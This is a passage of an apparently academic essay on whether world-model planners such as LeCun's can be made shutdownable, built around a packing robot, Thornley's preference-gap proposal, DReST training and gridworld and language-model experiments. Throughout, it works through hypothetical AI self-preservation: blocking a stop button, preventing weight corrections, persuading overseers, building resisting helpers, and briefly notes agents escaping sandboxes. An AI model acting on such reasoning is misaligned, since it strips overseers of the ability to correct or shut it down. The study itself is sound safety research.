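| 0.2 | A: 2.6 | B: 2.3 | Swap to B |
| 0.5 | B: 4 | A: 3.75 | Swap back to A |

The robot started the day with plan A and now has plan A again, but it has used one unit of energy on the two swaps. Under either weight, that is worse than keeping A throughout. Each choice was correct under the weight in use at the time, but no single ranking of the outcomes would produce all of these choices.

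Someone who watched the choices without knowing the weights might think there was a gap in the robot's preferences. Suppose the two settings come up equally often and in no visible order, so the robot picks A half the time. If a programmer trims A's energy use from 3 units to 2.9, the robot still picks A half the time, because A still wins at 0.5 and loses at 0.2. Yet it always picks the trimmed A over the original. This is the same pattern as in the ice cream shop.

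The difference shows when the robot can pay to get its way. With a weight of 0.2, it would use up to two extra units of energy to get B instead of A, and with a weight of 0.5 it would use up to one to get A instead of B. A robot like this might resist shutdown under one setting and allow it under another, but under each setting it would work for the result it currently ranks higher. (A planner could instead apply a whole set of weights at once and prefer a plan only when all of them agree, which is a different design.)

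### Random search

A planner that samples its plans chooses partly by chance, and random choice is also Thornley's sign that an agent lacks a preference. A common model of noisy choice separates the two. It gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T))

where d is how much less A costs than B, and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. When d is 0 the probability is one half. As T falls towards 0, the planner chooses the cheaper option almost every time.

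Without a button charge, the cost of Resist is 0.6 lower than the cost of Allow. The robot therefore resists 65% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. With a charge of 0.6, the plans have equal costs and the robot resists half the time. If the chance that blocking works then rises from 0.9 to 0.91, the cost of Resist falls by 0.02, and at a temperature of 0.1 the robot resists 55% of the time.

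The odds of A against B are exp(d/T) to 1. Lowering A's cost by any amount x multiplies these odds by exp(x/T), which is more than 1. Every improvement to A therefore raises the odds of A, however slightly, so the preferences have no gap, and the noise is added to a complete ranking.

Under a literal reading of Thornley's definition, this planner has no preferences, since there is no option it chooses every time. For noisy machines it makes more sense to ask whether improving an option changes the odds of choosing it. Detecting a change may take many trials. At a temperature of 1, the improved chance of blocking raises the rate of resistance only from 50% to about 50.5%, and a tester would need around 40,000 trials for that shift to reach two standard errors. The effect of a larger improvement would be detectable in far fewer trials.

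Actual planners use chance in other ways. Kim and colleagues weight each candidate plan that passes the safety check in proportion to exp(−cost/T), which for two candidates gives the formula above. But their planner averages the candidates instead of picking one. They also check the averaged plan for safety, because averaging a plan that steers left of a pillar with one that steers right can produce a plan that hits the pillar.

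In the cross-entropy method, chance determines which plans the planner scores, and the cost determines which of those it keeps. A packing robot might allow shutdown only because its search never came across Resist. This limit on its ability may not last. When Zholus and colleagues placed a large object between a simulated robot arm and its target, models with fewer than 300 million parameters tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side. Models with enough training learned to go round the object. Resist is also a kind of detour, because the robot gives up a box in the first step to gain more in the second. Better world models could make a planner more likely to find it.

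### Averages, worst cases and single predictions

Worst-case planning changes the robot's choice. The worst outcome of Allow costs 2 and the worst outcome of Resist costs 3, so a worst-case planner allows shutdown without any button charge.

This result is fragile, however. Suppose both plans also carry a 1% risk of a broken conveyor belt, which costs 100. Both worst cases now cost 100, so the plans tie. This is the violation of Independence described earlier. Packing an extra box in one of the better outcomes wouldn't break the tie, but the tie still isn't a gap, because the planner doesn't count the extra box as an improvement.

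The worst case also depends on which futures the planner considers. LeCun allows it either to sample possible futures or to go through a whole set of them. If the robot samples ten futures for Resist, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that blocking works in all ten. The worst cost in the sample is then 1, so the robot resists.

LeCun also suggests penalising variance, but that makes no difference here because both plans have a variance of 0.36. The robot still chooses the plan with the lower average cost, so it resists.

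Many current planners predict only one future for each plan. RoboJEPA does this, and *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic alternative, describes earlier JEPA planners that also rely on deterministic predictions. Such planners compare single predicted states rather than lotteries. Their ranking is complete, but probabilities affect it only through the prediction.

How they affect it depends on how the world model learns. RoboJEPA's training minimises absolute error. If a plan has two possible outcomes, the single prediction with the lowest average absolute error is the more likely outcome. A packing robot with a perfectly trained model of this kind would predict an early shutdown under Allow, at a cost of 2, and a late one under Resist, at a cost of 1. It would resist and ignore a 40% risk of breaking the belt. If both plans carried a 60% risk of breaking the belt, it would predict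 a broken belt for both and the plans would tie, so this planner violates Independence too.

The world model that Kim and colleagues use learns by minimising squared error, which pushes it towards predicting the average of the possible outcomes, and that average may not be a possible state. Suppose a representation records only position, and a manoeuvre is equally likely to leave a car three metres to the left or three metres to the right of its parking space. The model predicts that the car will end up in the space, at a cost of zero, so this manoeuvre gets a lower cost than one certain to leave the car one metre away.

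### The critic and the copied policy

The critic's forecasts can also rank plans differently from the fixed cost. Suppose the packing robot simulates only the first step and uses a critic to forecast the rest. The critic was trained on days when nobody pressed the stop button, so its forecasts always include a second step. It forecasts no unpacked boxes after Allow and one after Resist, so the robot allows shutdown.

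The robot behaves well here only because its critic's forecasts are wrong. LeCun suggests training the critic to minimise squared error, so with enough experience of shutdown attempts, some blocked and some not, its forecasts would approach the true averages of 1.8 for Allow and 1.2 for Resist. The robot would then start to resist, even though nobody had changed its intrinsic cost.

Experiments with learned costs show how much the choice of cost can matter. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) tested a planner that moved a ball to a target, sometimes through a doorway in a wall. The original cost measured how similar the predicted and target images were, so it often gave low costs to positions that were close to the target but on the wrong side of the wall. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a small network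 to adjust the cost, mainly by teaching it that later positions in a successful run should usually have a lower cost than earlier ones.

The world model and search method stayed the same, but success rose from 54% to 98%. When the wall stood directly between ball and target, success rose from 4 of 23 trials to 22 of 23. On layouts that the network had not seen in training, the learned cost agreed with the true order of distances in 85.8% of comparisons, up from 71.9%. Both costs give complete rankings, but the learned cost suited the task much better, so a complete ranking is not necessarily the one the designer wanted.

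Learned safety costs have the same weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a cost that covers only collisions may leave out excessive force, spills or dropped objects. It also notes that methods which trade reward against a safety budget may keep to the budget only on average if the learned cost is inaccurate.

The copied policy follows the cost less closely, because it imitates the planner's past choices and doesn't calculate a cost when it acts. Suppose the packing robot's policy learned to cover the button before anyone added a button charge. If a programmer then sets the charge at 1, the planner's choice changes at once, but the policy keeps covering the button until somebody retrains it.

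The argument that a planner's ranking must be complete doesn't apply to this policy either. A network that maps situations directly to actions could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, or it could choose between two options at fixed odds even after one was slightly improved. Imitating a planner gives the policy no particular reason to develop these patterns. But a policy can have them, while a cost-minimising planner cannot, and Thornley's training for random choice applies to policies.

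### Correcting the cost

Corrigibility includes letting designers change the cost if it is wrong. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be protected from both learning and "external modifications". That would keep a cost term for the button from eroding, but it would also prevent designers from correcting a mistake in that term, unless "external" excludes changes made by the designers.

A planner may also have its own reason to prevent a correction. Suppose the energy weight is 0.2 today and a programmer plans to raise it to 0.5 overnight. Tomorrow the robot must choose between plans A and B, and it would choose B with the old weight but will choose A with the new one. Under today's weight, B has a cost of 2.2 and A has a cost of 2.6, so preventing the change would lower the cost by 0.4. Each unit of energy adds 0.2 to the cost, so today's planner would use up to two units to prevent the change.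 If the new weight affected ten such jobs, it would use up to twenty.

More generally, let F be the total cost under the present weights, a the plan the robot would choose with those weights, and a′ the plan it would choose after the change. Since a has the lowest F of all available plans, F(a′) can't be lower than F(a). So, judged by its present weights, the robot never gains from a change that affects only its later choices, and it loses unless a′ has the same F as a.

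This reason arises only if the planner scores the future by its present weights and its world model represents several things:

- that someone may change the weights;
- that the machine's later actions depend on the weights it has then;
- that something the machine can do now would make the change less likely.

The predictions must also reach far enough ahead to include choices made after the change. If the planner instead scored each future state by the weights in force at that time, it could have the opposite incentive, to bring about a change to weights close to zero, because every future would then have a low cost.

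LeCun's basic planning loop doesn't meet these conditions, because the world model simulates a fixed list of actions from the actor. A change of weights tomorrow doesn't alter tomorrow's actions in this simulation, so it doesn't raise the predicted cost. But a world model can learn by observation that the robot's actions stop having any effect after shutdown. A fairly simple planner could therefore have reason to block its stop button long before it had reason to protect its weights.

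The RoboJEPA planner is in this position. A user changes its cost by supplying a new goal image, and the planner cannot predict that its goal will change. More advanced machines might be able to predict such changes. LeCun suggests giving an agent a separate model of itself, mainly to predict how its actions affect its body, and a richer version might also predict its later choices. A critic could have a similar effect without any model of the weights. If high costs had often followed the sight of a programmer at the console, the critic would predict high costs for such states, and the planner would avoid them.

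Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that several of the intrinsic costs LeCun proposes would work against human control. A robot whose cost rises when its battery is low has reason to secure its own power supply, because people might decline to recharge it. Curiosity gives it a similar reason to avoid depending on people for new experiences. Byrnes adds that removing these terms wouldn't solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

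Byrnes also doubts that the social terms would work. LeCun mentions empathy and the company of humans but gives no method for measuring them, so Byrnes supplies one. People would label video frames for signs such as joy, praise and pain, and designers would train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. The frozen network might give wrong scores to situations unlike any in its training, and the critic that forecasts those scores might also be wrong. A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for whatever scores best. In Byrnes's example, the network gives an excellent score to a situation in which the machine has strapped people to beds and drugged them until they praise it.

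Byrnes says he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the world model's representations rather than raw video, which might make some of these errors less likely. Byrnes answered that both problems would remain and that people would find the representations harder to label. He added that the representations change as the world model learns. A cost function that never changes could then score the same situation differently, because its input would have changed. This is a serious problem for the claim that an immutable cost prevents drift. Current planners avoid part of it by freezing the encoder that produces their representations.

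Roman Leventov, another commenter, considers immutability a matter of degree. Developers could update the cost slowly and carefully between versions, and slow the world model's learning so that the cost and the people overseeing it could keep up. This leaves room for correction but limits how much the machine can learn while in use.

LeCun, however, blamed poor oversight and badly built sandboxes for recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The packing robot is also doing exactly what it was asked to do when it covers its button to minimise the number of unpacked boxes.

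To update the cost between versions, people must also be able to take the old version out of service. If the robot shuts down when told, programmers can replace its cost module while it is off. But a planner that predicts this replacement has a further reason to resist shutdown, because its cost estimate for shutting down includes what the robot would do tomorrow under the new weights as well as the boxes left unpacked today.

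## What are gaps in preference meant to do, and how are they trained?

A button charge has to outweigh the packing robot's reason for resisting shutdown. Thornley proposes removing that reason instead. A robot that doesn't rank late shutdowns against early ones gains nothing by delaying shutdown, however many boxes it could pack in the second step.

### Separate rankings for separate shutdown times

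Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

This gives the packing robot two separate rankings. Among trajectories that end after step 1, it prefers leaving two boxes unpacked to leaving three. Among those that end after step 2, it prefers leaving none to leaving one. But it picks at random between shutting down early for certain with three boxes unpacked and shutting down late for certain with none unpacked. It would do so even if the late shutdown came with a hundred extra boxes packed. No improvement or worsening closes a gap between trajectories of different lengths, unlike the gap in the ice cream example, which raisins were enough to close.

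The content of each ranking hardly matters for shutdown, and Thornley makes his case with an agent that cares only about paperclips. He offers POST as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to make an agent do what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Trajectory length is a simpler target than either of those because developers can observe it directly.

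### From trajectories to lotteries

Choosing at random between trajectories of different lengths would be dangerous if the robot were certain of the outcomes. If it were certain that Allow meant stopping after step 1 and Resist meant stopping after step 2, it would choose between them at random and so would sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain in this way. If an agent gives some shutdown time a probability of zero and updates its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence can raise that probability. It would also bet against that shutdown time at any odds. A competent agent therefore gives at least a small probability to every length under every plan. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Allow and Resist are same-length because both can end after either step.

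Planners that predict a single future for each plan, such as RoboJEPA's, don't meet this condition. If such a planner somehow had POST preferences, it would choose between Allow and Resist at random. The proposal needs a world model that predicts several futures and their probabilities.

POST covers only trajectories, so Thornley extends it to lotteries. Under the extended condition, the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) derives this condition from POST and three others.

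For lotteries with no length in common, Negative Dominance is the only condition needed besides POST to show that the agent prefers neither. Under Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the other. If one lottery always ends early and the other always ends late, POST rules out any preference between their results, so the agent can't prefer either lottery to the other.

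The proof is harder for lotteries that share some lengths but not all. It uses Acyclicity, which forbids preferences that run in a circle, and Non-Arbitrariness. Under Non-Arbitrariness, an agent that has any preference between lotteries of this kind must prefer one option to another if it is likely enough to prefer the result of the first and never prefers the result of the other. Suppose that a two-thirds chance is likely enough, that the agent earns money for its user, and that three states of the world are equally likely.

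| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

Each option has a better outcome than the one below it in two states. In the remaining state, one outcome is early and the other late, so the agent doesn't rank them. So it should prefer A to B, B to C and so on down to F. But F also has a better outcome than A in two states, so the agent should prefer F to A, and its preferences form a cycle. The agent can avoid the cycle only by having no preferences between lotteries of this kind. The argument for shutdown uses only the result about lotteries with no length in common, so a reader who doubts Non-Arbitrariness can still accept what follows.

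### No paying to shift the odds

The next condition, which Thornley calls "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts", is that an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop that gives away a cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. If the server offers to bias the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar, a customer with no preference between any of the flavours has no reason to pay.

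Thornley expects competent agents to follow this rule without special training. An agent sent to fetch coffee would waste its user's money if it bribed the barista for the right-hand cup instead of an identical left-hand one, and ordinary training would discourage that.

Thornley and colleagues also prove that breaking the rule is wasteful. Suppose a customer chooses freely between pistachio and mint on half of all days, and picks each half the time. On the other days a wheel with even odds decides, but the customer pays a dollar to raise the chance of mint to 90%. The customer gets mint 70% of the time overall, but could get it just as often without paying by leaving the wheel alone and choosing mint on 90% of the free days.

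This proof assumes that the agent sometimes gets a free choice between the things it doesn't rank. For shutdown, that would mean a free choice between lotteries with no length in common, and Thornley argues that competent agents never face one in deployment. The proof therefore applies to training, where developers can set up such choices. The habit then has to carry over to deployment, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

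POST for lotteries and the rule against costly shifts together imply Neutrality. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take two same-length lotteries, X and Y. Suppose that, given at least one shutdown time, the agent prefers X to Y, and that given each of the others it either prefers X or is indifferent.
2. Split both lotteries by shutdown time. X becomes p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + …, where X₁ is what X offers given the earliest shutdown and p₁ is the probability of that shutdown. Y becomes q₁Y₁ + q₂Y₂ + … in the same way.
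3. X₁, X₂ and the rest have no lengths in common, so the agent lacks a preference between any two of them.
4. Choosing Y over X would therefore shift probability between things the agent doesn't rank, and it would make the result worse for at least one shutdown time and better for none. That is a costly shift, so the agent prefers X.

In the packing case, Resist's cost is one box higher than Allow's whether shutdown comes after step 1 (3 against 2) or after step 2 (1 against 0), so a neutral robot allows shutdown. It doesn't use the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gave Resist the lower average cost.

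The size of the job doesn't matter either. If the robot could pack y boxes in the second step, a late shutdown would leave it with 1 + y boxes packed under Allow and y under Resist. Allow results in one more packed box whether y is 2 or 100, whereas a robot that minimised expected cost needed a button charge above 79 when y was 100. Persuade, the plan to talk the person out of pressing the button, also uses up the first step, so a neutral robot rejects it and the designer doesn't have to define manipulation to rule it out.

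### When resisting costs nothing

The argument covers only cases where resisting shutdown has a drawback for the agent, which Thornley states as a separate premise, Resisting Shutdown is Costly. It requires that for every available way of resisting, there is a same-length way of allowing shutdown that the agent prefers given some shutdown time and ranks at least as high given all the others. For choices with more than two options, he adds a rule called Maximality, under which the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and picks at random among the rest. With these two premises, Neutrality implies that the agent never resists.

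Thornley thinks resistance almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. If the packing robot could block the shutdown order while still packing its first box, resisting and allowing shutdown would leave the same number of boxes unpacked for each shutdown time. Neutrality wouldn't rule out either plan, so the robot might resist at random. But a button charge of just 0.01 would be enough to make it allow shutdown. Gaps therefore make a weak penalty useful, provided it covers the method of resistance the robot has found.

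One exception is accidental resistance. Thornley describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The factory blocks the button, but the agent gave up no paperclips to build it there. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

Another exception arises when the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Thornley gives an example with paperclips.

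| Plan | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | probability 0.9, 1 paperclip | probability 0.1, 3 paperclips |
| Resist | probability 0.1, 0 paperclips | probability 0.9, 10 paperclips |

The agent reasons that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be powerful, and a powerful agent could make 10 paperclips. Allow is better given an early shutdown and Resist is better given a late one, so Neutrality doesn't apply. Under Neutrality+, a stronger condition, the agent adds up its expected utility given each shutdown time, so it would favour Resist by 10 to 4.

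Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. If the agent allowed shutdown and stayed on anyway, that would also be good news for it, since it would suggest that people are willing to let it work, and he expects this to matter more. Evidence of the agent's power should also count for less as the agent learns how powerful it is. His most ingenious reply is that succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent that reasons this way would prefer a feeble attempt, which in his example yields 11 paperclips if it works but raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

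That reply depends on the agent inferring something particular from easy success, and POST doesn't ensure that it will. A small penalty wouldn't be enough here either. Neutrality would favour Allow only if the penalty reduced the 10 paperclips to 3 or fewer. Designers would have to estimate how much an agent might infer from its own success, which is the kind of estimate POST was supposed to make unnecessary.

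An agent could also build other agents that resist on its behalf. Thornley points out that the agent's easiest way to get helpers would be to copy itself, and that exact copies would be neutral too. To build helpers without the gaps, the agent would probably have to train them, which people could more easily notice.

Critics also worry that an agent with gaps can trade itself into a worse position, and may fill the gaps to protect itself. Suppose the packing robot holds a guarantee of a late shutdown with no boxes unpacked. It might swap this for an early shutdown with two boxes unpacked, since it doesn't rank the two, and then swap that for a late shutdown with one box unpacked, which is worse than what it started with. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Thornley answers that the agent can use resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. For example,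 it could refuse any swap for something worse than an option it had already given up. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, because it lets past events affect a preference between present options. Thornley replies that a designer only needs it to be possible. LeCun's planner starts planning afresh after every few actions, so it would need some extra engineering to keep a record of the options it had given up.

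### Rewarding random choice

To train an agent to satisfy POST, developers have to make it choose at random between trajectory lengths. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this, because when an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, some fixed choice of action always does at least as well as a random one. Thornley and colleagues therefore hide some information from the agent. Their method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), places the agent in the same situation many times in a row and gives it less reward for repeating a length it has already chosen. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to randomise.

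In run number i of the series, an agent that collects something of value c receives

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this run, and k is the number of lengths available. The fraction (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its runs evenly. The reward therefore shrinks when the agent has chosen a length more often than that and grows when it has chosen it less often. The most the agent could have collected in a run of that length is m, and dividing by it makes a perfect short run and a perfect long run count equally.

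Suppose the packing robot does two runs with λ = 0.9. It can pack at most one box in a short run and three in a long run. It always packs as many as it can, so c/m adds up to 1 in every run. In the first run it gets a reward of 1, whichever length it chooses. If it chooses the same length in the second run, N is 1 and it gets 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949. If it switches, N is 0 and it gets 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.054.

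| Chance of choosing a long run | Chance that the two runs differ | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.949 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.968 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.001 |

The robot earns the most reward when it is equally likely to choose either length, because the runs are then most likely to differ. It also earns more by packing well, because the discount is always positive. If it packed only two of the three boxes in a long run, it would lose a third of that run's reward. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected DReST reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

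They measure the two parts of this behaviour separately. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness:

Neutrality score = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

L is the length of the run, and the sum covers every available length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The score measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. It doesn't measure Neutrality, the condition that the agent won't give anything up to change the odds of each length.

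The Usefulness score compares what the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length:

Usefulness score = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l)/max E(C | L = l)

C is the total value collected, and E(C | L = l) is its expected value in runs of length l. If a robot chooses short and long runs equally often, and packs the only box in short runs and two of the three boxes in long runs, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

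### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues published the first tests in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. They used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coins' value, and each agent did 131,072 runs.

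The ordinary agents learned to press the button nearly every time. On average they scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the best coin for whichever length they had chosen. They scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

Thornley and colleagues also tested training without the division by m, since developers often won't know the most that an agent could achieve in a real task. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the value of another, which the agent could collect in a run of a different length. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89–11 between the two lengths, so a rough estimate of m is enough to keep some randomness in the agent's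 choice.

The ice cream pattern appears only when these agents' choices are combined, because each agent trained on a single board. On one board, agents always took a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1 in long runs, but chose at random between a long run with a coin worth 2 and a short run with a coin worth 1. On another board, different agents chose at random between a long run and a short run that each had a coin worth 1. A single agent that made all these choices would have a gap in its preferences.

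In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many boards at once. They used 976 boards for training and 200 for the final test, and no test layout appeared in training in any form. They tried two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Agent | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
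| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

A Neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79–21, so random choice carried over to new boards, though imperfectly. The DReST agents also scored higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had scored higher on the training boards, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting those boards too closely.

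### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds. Each prompt offered five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. The trained model always chose either the best short run (564 of 1,000 test prompts) or the best long run (436).

This is closer to the ice cream test, because a single model made all the choices. The long run's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short run's, and the model still chose nearly at random between the two lengths across the prompts. But whenever it chose a long run, it took the better coin. Improvements large enough to determine its choice within a length therefore didn't give it a preference between lengths.

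For safety, it matters more whether such a model would refuse to give up reward for a later shutdown. In 100 further prompts, the model could earn more on average by influencing a human overseer, but less for each given length. A model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. The drop is large, but a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would score roughly the same as the DReST model.

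A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this more carefully with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 2,048 training prompts describe ordinary jobs, such as writing a policy memo, and offer a better and a worse result for each of two shutdown times. When tested on new kinds of job after training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the two times and almost never chose the worse result.

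The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind not used in training, with the same structure as Allow and Resist. In one, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time changing those chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Changing the chances raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for each shutdown time by 1, so a neutral model would leave them alone.

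| Model | Mean probability of paying | Prompts on which paying is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.227 | 0.0% |

A general increase in randomness would have moved both models towards 0.5, but Qwen went well past it and Llama moved further away. Training on choices between certain outcomes therefore did affect how the models treated costly shifts in probability. This is the best evidence so far that the habit carries over to such shifts. Both models still fall well short of Neutrality, which requires a model to refuse these shifts every time. A model that paid to delay shutdown in 30% of cases would not be safe to rely on.

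Control prompts gave mixed results. Qwen favoured changing the shutdown time when this improved the score for each length, and was close to indifferent when the change was free, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to change it in both cases. It may have learned a general aversion to interfering with shutdown, which would make it safer in this test but isn't what POST is meant to produce. The prompts also listed every probability and score, so they don't test whether an agent would recognise during real work that a way of resisting shutdown would lower its score for each length.

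### Planners with a cost written by hand

DReST gives the most reward for choosing randomly between trajectory lengths, and training adjusts a policy's parameters towards that behaviour. LeCun's planner chooses by searching for the lowest total cost, not through trainable parameters of that kind, so reward can't change that rule.

Writing the DReST discount into the cost, as a term that rises when the robot repeats a length, would not create a gap in preference. A planner with access to the machine's memory of past states could work out which length it chose last time and choose the other. It would then alternate, and on each run it would prefer one length and give something up to get it. If the designer hid the memory, the term could no longer depend on past choices. Dividing by m would then make the best short run and the best long run exactly equal in cost, but this would be indifference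 rather than a gap, because packing one box fewer on the long run would break the tie.

Thornley and colleagues encounter a similar problem with value-based methods, which are training algorithms that estimate a value for each action and normally choose the action with the highest value. Standard versions can't learn to choose at random. Turning the values into probabilities, as the temperature formula does for costs, doesn't solve the problem, because it would leave some probability on every bad action. A POST agent should choose at random between lengths but reliably avoid bad results within each length.

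Gaps in preference could be trained more easily into the learned parts of LeCun's machine. Developers could train its reactive policy with DReST much as they train other policies. During training, they would have to hide the record of earlier lengths and stop the policy from simply imitating the planner, which would teach it the planner's preferences again. Even then, the gaps would affect only what the robot does without planning, and a complicated scheme to block a stop button would probably come from planning.

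The critic is a less promising place for DReST. PPO and A2C also use critics, and with DReST their estimates keep shifting as the agent's recent choices change the rewards. But those critics only help to train a policy, which then makes the random choice. LeCun's planner would add the critic's forecast to the cost and minimise the total. If the critic forecast lower costs for long runs one day and for short runs the next, the robot would behave like the one whose energy weight kept changing. Each day, it would give up other things to get the shutdown time that its critic then favoured.

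### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly, and that their losses have no upper limit. In his example, a run lasts two moves, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and that wouldn't change if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The Usefulness score doesn't measure this loss. It compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length, so both agents get the maximum score.

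Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will wish you had kept the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing leaves you $10 better off whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, but paying makes that much less likely. Thornley agrees that you should pay, because you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so its reasoning is consistent. But this doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, since the user may well prefer the long run even if the agent doesn't.

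Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent could score well on expected coins only by preferring longer runs, which might lead it to resist shutdown. Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the requirement that agents pursue their goals competently. The revised paper leaves it to future experiments to measure how well neutral agents do when the score isn't adjusted for length.

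The loss in Thorstad's example can grow without limit in coins, but not as a share of the total. If the agent chooses evenly between two lengths and collects all it can in each, it gets on average at least half of what it would get by always taking the better length. With ten lengths, it might get only a tenth. Thornley would add that agents doing their work choose between same-length lotteries, so they wouldn't choose at random whether to keep working. They can also accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later, although Neutrality alone doesn't make them do so.

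Part of the loss also comes from shutdown itself. In the packing case, the neutral robot packs an expected 1.2 boxes instead of 1.8. Any other robot that chose Allow would lose the same 0.6 boxes, whether it did so because of a button charge, a hard constraint or respect for the person's wishes.

Thorstad's objection has more force when nobody wants the agent to stop. Suppose that a supervisor plans to switch the packing robot off at six o'clock but would let it run until seven if it spent a minute asking. Asking would mean less packing done by any given shutdown time, so a neutral robot never asks, even with a hundred boxes left to pack. Neutral agents can still protect themselves from ordinary accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting robot hit by a car has not received that signal, so its trajectory can be the same length as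 one in which it waits for the traffic to pass, and it can prefer to wait.

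## Do hard guardrail constraints leave useful gaps?

People write the cost in LeCun's planner by hand, so training can't easily put gaps in it. The planner's guardrails might be another way to create them. If a guardrail is a hard constraint, the planner excludes plans that violate it instead of adding to their cost, and a plan with no cost has no obvious place in a ranking.

Constrained planning has two stages. The planner checks each candidate plan x against the guardrail, then chooses the plan with the lowest task cost among those that pass:

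minimise C(x) over all plans with R(x) ≤ δ

C(x) is the plan's expected task cost, R(x) is the probability that it violates the guardrail, and δ is the highest probability the designer will accept. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests a rule of this kind. Kim and colleagues' parking planner already works much like this, keeping only manoeuvres that pass a safety check.

### What happens to forbidden plans

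Every permitted plan has a task cost, so the planner can rank any two of them. A gap would have to involve at least one forbidden plan, and designers can treat those in several ways. For example, suppose a rule forbids interfering with the stop button. A robot could break it by covering the button with a box or by cutting the button's wire. Both plans leave two boxes unpacked.

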